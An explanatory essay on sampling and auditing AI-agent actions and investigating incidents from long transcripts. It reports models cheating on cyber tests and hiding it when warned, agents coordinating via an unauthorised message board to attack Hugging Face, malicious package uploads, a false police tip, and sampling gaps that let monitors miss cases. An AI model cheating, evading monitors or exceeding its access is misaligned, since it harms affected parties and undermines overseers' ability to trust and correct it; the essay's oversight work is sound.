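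The other 20 checks guard against a wrong risk score. If the score treats a dangerous kind of action as safe, the 136 checks can't reveal it. But the 20 checks are a weak safeguard, because even if they find nothing bad for a month, there could still be 244 bad actions a day among the other 98%. They would expose a score that was badly wrong, such as one that ignored a tool agents often misuse, but not one that was subtly wrong.

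The organisation can base a risk score on its existing logs. Its fast filter flags about 4,254 actions a day, and the slower reasoning check clears about 4,050 of them. These cleared actions are 8% of all passed actions but contain 61% of the misses (0.52 of 0.85 a day). Reviewing 136 of them a day would find a miss about every two months. That is slower than the 11-day estimate, but it relies on Anthropic's measured error rates instead of a guess about where misses lie.

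Anthropic has reported misses of this kind. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage of the company's internal monitoring flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage, which discards 95% of what the first one flags, concentrates on more serious dangers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's human reviewers also made mistakes, dismissing correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Dismissed flags are therefore worth auditing.

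*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests other sessions to check, including those with tool errors, those that nearly ran out of steps, and those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. An agent that finished a hard task in three steps may have found an unintended shortcut.

Targeted searches still depend on someone having thought of the problem. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examines a rule-based detector that had no category for "quiet replacement", a behaviour that made up between 10% and 85% of the fault events the researchers could classify. Someone had to read transcripts the detector had passed to find this gap, because more checks on what it flagged would not have revealed it.

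### Correcting for uneven selection

Uneven sampling distorts the totals unless the organisation corrects for it. Suppose a month of 4,680 checks finds three bad actions, all in the riskiest 2%. Applying that 0.064% rate to the whole month would give about 960 misses, which is far too high because the auditors checked most heavily where misses were most likely.

The correction is to weight each find by one over its selection probability. In the riskiest group, the auditors check one action in 7.3, so each find there stands for 7.3 actions, and three finds give an estimate of 22 misses for the month. The assumptions imply about 25. In symbols, if $b_i$ is 1 for a bad action and 0 for a good one, and $\pi_i$ is the action's chance of selection,

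$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sample}} \frac{b_i}{\pi_i}$$

This estimate is right on average however the checks are divided up. A bad action enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and then adds $1/\pi_i$, so its average contribution is exactly 1. The estimate for any single month can still be far off. Finding one bad action among the other 98% would add 2,440 to the estimate, because each check there represents that many actions. It is sensible to report the two groups separately and, after such a find, to take more samples nearby before announcing a total.

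The formula fails if an action has no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a group that nobody samples. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, which excludes steps without a tool call because they seem harmless. He argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of being checked, even if nobody can think what might go wrong. Following this advice takes little effort, and the imaginary organisation already does so with its 20 checks a day.

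### Actions, sessions or sources

The organisation could sample whole sessions or sources instead of actions. A reviewer who reads a complete session can see errors that build up over many steps, but reading each one takes 45 minutes, so 13 hours of review a day covers only 17 sessions. Sampling sources means picking a web page or an email sender at random and looking at what agents did after reading that page or that sender's emails. This suits an organisation worried about misleading documents, because one bad page may affect dozens of sessions that each look fine.

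The choice also affects the statistics, because bad actions tend to cluster. When AISI reviewed all 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in which an agent had sent malicious code to a real software project, it found 19 problem cases in 10 of the runs. So 8% of runs had a problem, and those runs averaged about two each. A reviewer who read 12 runs at random would have had a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the 10.

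Clustering makes checks within one session partly redundant. The imaginary organisation's sessions average 50 gated actions, so its auditors could use up their daily checks on three complete sessions. If all three were clean, the auditors would still have very little evidence about the other 997, and up to 63% of all sessions could contain a bad action. The same number of checks drawn from the whole day's actions would reach about 145 sessions.

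A sample spread across sessions can reveal a session with several bad actions. Anthropic relies on this in its internal monitoring, where one monitor reads a random 25% of the steps in which an agent acts, along with the conversation that led to them. Anthropic estimates that this covers most of the text because sessions contain many actions. In a session with ten actions, the chance that at least one enters the sample is 94%.

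The organisation should probably sample actions across many sessions and read the whole session whenever a sampled action turns out to be bad. For each check, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests reading a few turns before and after the moment of interest, perhaps five on each side, which can be more useful than reading everything.

### What AISI's monitor may have missed

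The same ideas help interpret counts from an automated monitor. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports how often five models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. AISI counted it as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited, such as attacking the software that ran the test. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

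A language model monitor read the record of every run and labelled both the run and its individual actions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the monitor's results. The standard 95% intervals account only for chance, not for the monitor's errors.

| Model (475 runs each) | Runs with detected cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 17% |
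| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the percentages as lower bounds because the monitor may have overlooked some cases. If, hypothetically, the monitor missed 20% of the cheating and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's real rate would be 14.1% divided by 0.8, or 17.6%.

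As in Anthropic's test of auto mode, the test set leaves out cases that nobody noticed, so the estimated miss rate is probably too low. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs would partly solve this. GPT-5.4 had about 408 unflagged runs. If experts read 60 of these at random and found no cheating, the rule of three would put the share of cheating among the unflagged runs below 5%, or about 20 runs. The overall rate would then be between 14% and about 18%, provided the experts recognised cheating when they saw it.

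Asking the agents would have taken less work but been much less reliable. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

### Planted cases and changes of model

Planted cases can measure a miss rate much faster than waiting for real misses. With about 220 realistic dangerous actions, run through the check where they can do no harm, the organisation could measure a 17% miss rate to within about five percentage points. It could then estimate its real misses from its real catches. If the check catches 4.15 dangerous actions a day and misses 17% of those it sees, it misses

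$$4.15 \times \frac{0.17}{0.83} = 0.85$$

a day. That takes a few days' work instead of three years. But the estimate holds only if the planted cases are as hard to detect as the real ones, and people can plant only the problems they have thought of. Random sampling is slow but can turn up problems that nobody expected, so the organisation needs both.

The planted cases should go through the whole system. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage of its monitoring flagged four of them to researchers. With only five cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic also says it regularly updates the filters in that stage without measuring how the changes affect detection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that developers should report how reliably they catch problems from end to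 end, after allowing for gaps in coverage, failures of the automated monitor and mistakes by human reviewers.

When a company changes its model, it has to start counting again. A clean month under the old model is evidence only about that model, and combining its checks with the new month's would produce a limit that applies to neither model. The company also can't predict the new rate from the new model's capability. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased, and suggests that each model's training matters more.

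Suppose an update increases the organisation's misses tenfold, to 8.5 a day. If they follow the old pattern, the stratified sample will find one almost every day. If they all come from actions that the risk score rates as safe, finding one will take over nine months. The old pattern is most likely to change when there is an update, so it would be sensible to rerun the planted cases that day and move some checks from the riskiest 2% to the rest for the first few weeks.

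### What AI developers sample

Anthropic is unusually open about its sampling rates. The table lists the rates from its April 2026 risk report for automated monitoring of most employees' use of its models.

| What the monitor reads | Where it comes from | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output, including written reasoning | Most common agent programs | All |
| Model's output, including written reasoning | Other use that appears to involve tools | 5% |
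| Output and the conversation before it | Steps with an action, in the most common agent programs | 25% |
| Output and the conversation before it | Other use that appears to involve tools | 0.2% |
| Output and the conversation before it | Any traffic | A further 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. These rates amount to a stratified sample, with a thin random layer over the rest. According to thezvi, who quotes Anthropic's August report, most of the rates had not changed four months later, but the company said the extra layer was not consistent.

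Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from this system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a developer, probably Anthropic, whose monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 to people. The same system flags one or two of every thousand transcripts, so it must process between 50 and 100 million a week. People therefore read at most about one in a million.

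Those 50 are the transcripts that looked most suspicious, so they can't be used to calculate how much the monitors miss. That requires reading transcripts chosen regardless of their score. Anthropic did some of this for the monitoring of its training and for one automated evaluation. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of them chosen at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the monitors' scores. They noticed few important misses, but outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the miss rate without knowing how many transcripts were read. If the researchers spent ten hours on random transcripts at 45 minutes each (both figures are assumptions), they would have read 13. Even if they found no problems in those, up to about 20% of the rest could still have them.

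A later review used stratification openly. After discovering that a large set of contractors' conversations had run without its bioweapon filters, Anthropic had a model scan every message that people had sent in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

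Staff used their time sensibly by reading everything in the group of most concern and a sample of the more predictable group. The 30 exercises they sampled were clean, but up to about 35 of the 378 could still involve misuse. Staff chose only from flagged transcripts, so their reading can't show how much harmful content the scan missed.

Sampling was much sparser for tests of new models. Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since expanded its monitoring and added a check that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment. These changes are a better remedy than a larger sample for break-ins to other people's systems, which someone needs to stop while they are happening.

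### Can audits deter agents?

In tax and financial auditing, random checks are useful even when they find nothing, because people who might be checked behave better. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. Suppose a taxpayer can hide income and save £1,000, but an audit would cost them £4,000 more than honesty would have. (All the figures are invented.) If the tax office audits a share $a$ of returns, hiding the income pays on average only when

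$$(1-a)\times 1{,}000 > a \times 4{,}000$$

which means when $a$ is below 20%. In general, for a gain $G$ and a loss $L$, the audit rate has to exceed $G/(G+L)$. If auditors notice only 60% of hidden income, the tax office has to audit a third of returns to have the same effect.

If an audit costs £200 and recovers £5,000 from each person caught cheating, the tax office gains from auditing only when more than 4% of people cheat. If everyone were honest, the office would have no financial reason to audit, but if it stopped, cheating would pay. In equilibrium, therefore, 4% of people cheat and the office audits 20% of returns at random. The office does better if it can publicly commit to auditing slightly more than 20%, because cheating then never pays. It still has to choose returns at random, since people who knew the schedule could cheat safely when no audit was due.

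At the imaginary organisation, a uniform sample covers 0.3% of passed actions. If reviewers recognise 60% of the bad actions they see, the loss from being caught would have to be about 530 times the gain from a bad action to deter a calculating agent. For the riskiest 2% of actions, where the sample covers 13.7%, the loss would have to be 11 times the gain.

It isn't clear what that loss would be for an agent. Agents don't pay fines, and a new session usually starts with no memory of the last one. Many bad actions are mistakes, and a penalty won't deter an agent that doesn't realise it has misread a request. Even a model that recognises the problem may go ahead. AISI saw cases in which a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

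An experiment that thezvi describes tested the effect of announcing a check more directly. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. When a coding task was presented as a test for such behaviour, the trained model cheated significantly less, but the version without this training cheated about as often as before. Other warnings made things worse, because the trained model often tried to hide its cheating when told that someone would check for it. Anthropic trained this model to behave badly, so ordinary models may react differently, but the result is a good reason not to rely on deterrence.

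Developers can train a model away from behaviour that an audit finds, which is something like a penalty. But this training may also teach the model to avoid detection. When Anthropic added a new monitor to its training environments, it modified the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

Audits can still reduce harm by finding bad actions that an agent repeats, as models often do. If an agent repeats a bad action five times in the riskiest group, there is a 52% chance that the sample includes at least one instance, compared with under 2% for a uniform sample. The organisation can then remove the access that made the action possible, but this won't recover money the agent has already sent in an irreversible payment.

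Deterrence should work better on the people who work with the agents than on the agents themselves. An engineer who knows that a colleague will recheck a random sample of approvals has a reason to read the next request, and the engineer, unlike the agent, will remember the last audit.

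## Investigating incidents when the records are too long to read

When an audit or alarm turns up something serious, someone has to find out what happened, which agents took part and whether there are more cases. The evidence is in the transcripts, which can contain far more text after a large incident than any team could read.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

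According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

OpenAI then invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, and two main sets of records:

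| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which reduced to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, often many millions of tokens each |

Suppose the average transcript held 3 million tokens. The whole set would contain 3.9 billion tokens, or 2.9 billion words. At 238 words a minute, one person would need about 205,000 hours to read it, which is 137 years at six hours a day and 250 days a year. Three people reading at that pace for six days would finish about two thirds of one transcript.

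The investigators therefore had AI models do most of the reading. They used roughly $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of a model), or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no other payment. Hiring people to read everything once, at an assumed $50 an hour, would have cost about $10 million. But speed mattered more than cost. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to read 3.9 billion tokens in ten minutes.

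### From keyword search to spot checks

OpenAI first chose which transcripts to examine. For the first two visits, it selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. For the third, it used a simpler rule, including every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The simpler rule would also include agents that had read the board but never touched Hugging Face, which the earlier search could easily miss.

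The investigators then used AI analysts, which were agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to run twelve sweeps of the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. In each sweep, the model went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, consulted parts of the transcripts, and wrote a report.

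These reports came to well over a thousand pages. Assuming 500 words a page, reading them once would take 35 hours, or about two of each investigator's six days. The investigators didn't have time to make much use of the results from three of the twelve sweeps.

The third step was to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The messages were terse and full of invented abbreviations, so they made little sense without the transcripts, which show what the writer was trying to do and how a reader reacted. Before the third visit, for example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that was coordinating much of the work. They then sampled 30 transcripts at random and found that 9 of those agents had received assignments that originated with PHASEONE. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere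 from about 17% to 48%, but even 17% is too large for a minor role.

Tracing also requires knowing the order of events, but the transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent saw the current time, for instance in a reply from a website. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from neighbouring known times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger between clusters.

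Finally, the investigators checked some of the findings by hand. They read many messages and parts of many transcripts, mostly parts that an AI analyst had pointed out. This can show that a reported event didn't happen, but it is unlikely to uncover an event that no analyst reported, so they also read some passages chosen at random.

### Testing whether anything was missing

The investigators could use the message board to measure how complete the transcripts were, because each message must have come from a session. During the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst look for the session that produced each one. OpenAI later repeated the test with a larger sample, and the investigators repeated it on the final set.

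| Transcripts | Messages tested | Writer found |
|---|---|---|
| About 285, chosen by signs of intrusion | 15 about the attack, from a sample of 100 | 3, or 6 after a more thorough search by OpenAI |
| The same 285 | About 300 about the attack, from a sample of 2,000 | 25% |
| About 1,300, after adding all that mentioned the board | 100 on any subject | 99, including 93 with the exact action |

The first test used only 15 relevant messages, but it showed that most of the attack was missing from the set. The investigators told OpenAI, whose own test found that the set contained roughly 30% of the attack. OpenAI then invited them back to study a fuller set. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have published an account based on less than a third of the agents' activity, selected according to what OpenAI already suspected.

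The last row shows that the final set included nearly all the writers but not all of their activity, because some transcripts ended early and technical resets had erased parts of others. METR estimates that the final set covers a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

A sample of messages from one board can't reveal conversations held elsewhere. The agents had started another board five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the software store. The investigators thought the estimate was plausible but didn't check it carefully.

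The investigators did check what their filter had excluded. The agents began their messages with "zz", and the investigators had kept only entries that began this way, leaving out 18.8 million others. With an OpenAI researcher's help, they examined a random sample of the excluded entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

### Where the AI analysts went wrong

The investigators found several errors only after some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third was told to look for anything interesting, and many of its claims proved unfounded when checked, although it did find real examples of conflict between agents. METR expects that other errors remain.

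The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as harmless diagnostics. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was an attack and a deception. When the investigators asked a second analyst to recheck the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Both analysts ran on the same model, so the second opinion added little.

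Anthropic has seen the same thing in its own monitoring. In one of the break-ins it disclosed last summer, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly saying that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this case, because the reasoning led them to treat the upload as having no real consequences. People at Anthropic made a similar mistake in the company's first account of the break-ins, which accepted the models' statements about what they believed. The company has since written that it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis.

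Anthropic later ran a test that would suit many investigations. It showed the tool results from the Mythos 5 incident one at a time, without the earlier context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic also restarted the model from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. The model kept attacking when the signs of a real system became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This behaviour is better evidence about the model's motives than anything it wrote. METR's investigators couldn't run such tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

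The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they had no safeguard against it and weren't confident they would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified entries. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but they could have missed more careful ones.

METR responds to concerns about its reliance on AI by saying that a similar investigation in the time available would otherwise have been "completely infeasible". The reading-time estimate supports this, and three people couldn't have read everything even in a year. But with more time, they could have read all the analysts' reports and checked more of the claims. METR itself thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

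### How well AI readers find the faulty step

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test, because they could compare an AI reader's answers with errors that experts had marked in the research transcripts. They chose 1,000 transcripts with clear, verifiable errors and divided each into about 12 segments. The AI reader received the question and the segments and had to list the faulty ones. One measure was how often it correctly identified the first faulty segment.

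Simply giving a model the whole transcript works poorly, according to the study. The model may mistake ordinary exploration for an error, concentrate too much on the final answer, or miss an unsupported assumption that the agent made early and kept using. The researchers' own method, DRIFT, follows claims instead of judging each segment separately:

1. One model lists the agent's claims, where each first appears, where the agent starts to rely on it, and which later segments reuse it.
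2. Another checks the evidence for each important claim and labels it direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. A third decides which of the doubtful claims affected the answer, and marks the segments that relied on them.

In the earlier invented example about city buses, the agent found "a fleet of 400" in an old news article. Its search for fleet sizes was harmless. DRIFT is designed to find the step where the error began, which was when the agent divided by 400 as if it were the current total.

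DRIFT improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, both at finding the faulty segments and at identifying the first one. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a plain AI reader must have scored 70% or less in at least some settings. Real investigations are probably harder, because the benchmark leaves out transcripts with missing records or unclear errors, and every transcript in it has at least one fault. An investigator usually doesn't know whether a session contains a fault, and in the Hugging Face incident the cause of one agent's action was often in another agent's transcript.

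That investigation gives a rough idea of how accurate the AI analyst is on longer records. In the first tracing test, the analyst found the writers of three messages, and OpenAI's more thorough search found six in the same transcripts, so the analyst missed at least half. For the final test, the investigators told the analyst to search exhaustively and to try other methods if it failed, which may partly explain why it did so well. False alarms were also common. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting people returned ten cases, of which three to six were real.

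### Objections to the scope and to OpenAI's control

Critics argued that the investigation was too narrow to explain the incident. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Its reason for the end date was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators had agreed to answer seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

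The objection is fair about causes. The report can show what roughly 1,200 agents did that week and the reasons they wrote down, but not why the models were inclined to behave that way. METR acknowledges this and lists the excluded topics.

Critics also doubted that the report was independent, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information from it and could decline to invite the same investigators next time. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They signed a statement at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This gives some protection against hidden cuts, since they could have refused to sign.

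The effect on tone is harder to rule out. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and wording, and METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its substantive claims. But OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when they reported gaps, and the second time it gave them data that made its agents look worse.

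A company can offer more, as Anthropic did in a later agreement for METR's investigation of the Claude break-ins. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let its own employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

### A false police tip that took 81 days to report

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages for Anthropic. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records; it had been marked as spam and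 had never reached a detective. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were angry at hearing about it so late.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out two days after the company told the police. It reviews what Anthropic's models had done on real websites and servers, without naming the organisations involved. It groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a web-reading tool. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

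Anthropic had searched its past activity several times between July and October, and the aims of those searches probably explain much of the delay:

| Search | What it covered | Why it could miss the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests | The tip didn't come from a cybersecurity test |
| August | Recent internal tests of pre-release models | Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025 |
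| September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The aim was to find incidents as serious as the break-ins |

The July search had missed the fourth break-in because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a batch. Staff noticed only in August, while assembling files to share with METR. The September search found all four known break-ins again. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the search was complete, because a search that finds all four known cases could still miss up to about 60% of similar ones.

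A false tip is hard to find by searching for intrusions, because agents ordinarily fill in forms on public websites. Nothing breaks, and the text of the form may look reasonable. A complaint from the police would have been the quickest warning, but the spam filter had kept the tip from reaching them. A separate log of every form that agents submit to outside websites would be far shorter than the transcripts, and a person could search it in minutes for submissions to police, courts and hospitals. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

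### A procedure for long records

Suppose the imaginary organisation, which runs 1,000 sessions a day at 300,000 tokens each, learns that one of its agents has paid a forged invoice. It wants to know whether this happened at any other time in the past 30 days. Its agents ran 30,000 sessions in that period, and its five reviewers would need more than 60 years to read all 9 billion tokens.

The organisation should first preserve the records by copying the transcripts, including those of subagents, and suspending any automatic deletion. It should store the copies where neither the agents nor the people under investigation can change them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to systems running the software store, so METR couldn't entirely rule out that some messages had been altered. Tamper-evident logs would help investigators detect such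 changes. The organisation should also keep the exact model, prompts and settings so that investigators can rerun a step with different evidence.

A good search rule is simple enough for someone else to repeat and selects sessions by what the agent read or acted on. In this case, it could select every session in which an agent read an email from the forger's address or paid an account missing from the supplier list. A search for sessions that "look suspicious" would mainly find what the organisation already expects. Suppose 400 sessions match the rule.

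The organisation could check whether the set of 400 sessions is complete by using the bank's records, which the agents don't write. It could pick 60 random payments to unlisted accounts and look for the session behind each one. If all 60 trace to sessions in the set, then by the rule of three, probably less than 5% of such payments are missing. If ten don't, the selection rule or the archive has a gap, which the organisation should fix before anyone starts the analysis. It should also read a few sessions that the selection rule excluded.

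**The AI analysts should be independent of the agent.** At least one should run on a model from a different company than the agent's model, and it should first see the tool results without the agent's explanations. Each finding should include an exact quotation and its location, so that an ordinary program can confirm that the passage exists. To measure what the analysts miss, the organisation can take 20 harmless sessions, plant a forged account number in a copy of each, and count how many of the forged numbers the analysts report. The analysts shouldn't be able to tell which sessions are copies.

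Someone should list the claims that would change what the organisation does next, such as how much money it lost, which suppliers it has to warn and whether an employee approved the payments. Reviewers should then check these claims by hand, reading the original passages and the text around them. Assuming each claim takes 45 minutes, the five reviewers could check 40 in a day. A claim that something never happened needs a different check, because there is no passage to read. For example, before telling its other suppliers that they weren't affected, the organisation should look for their payments in the bank's records.
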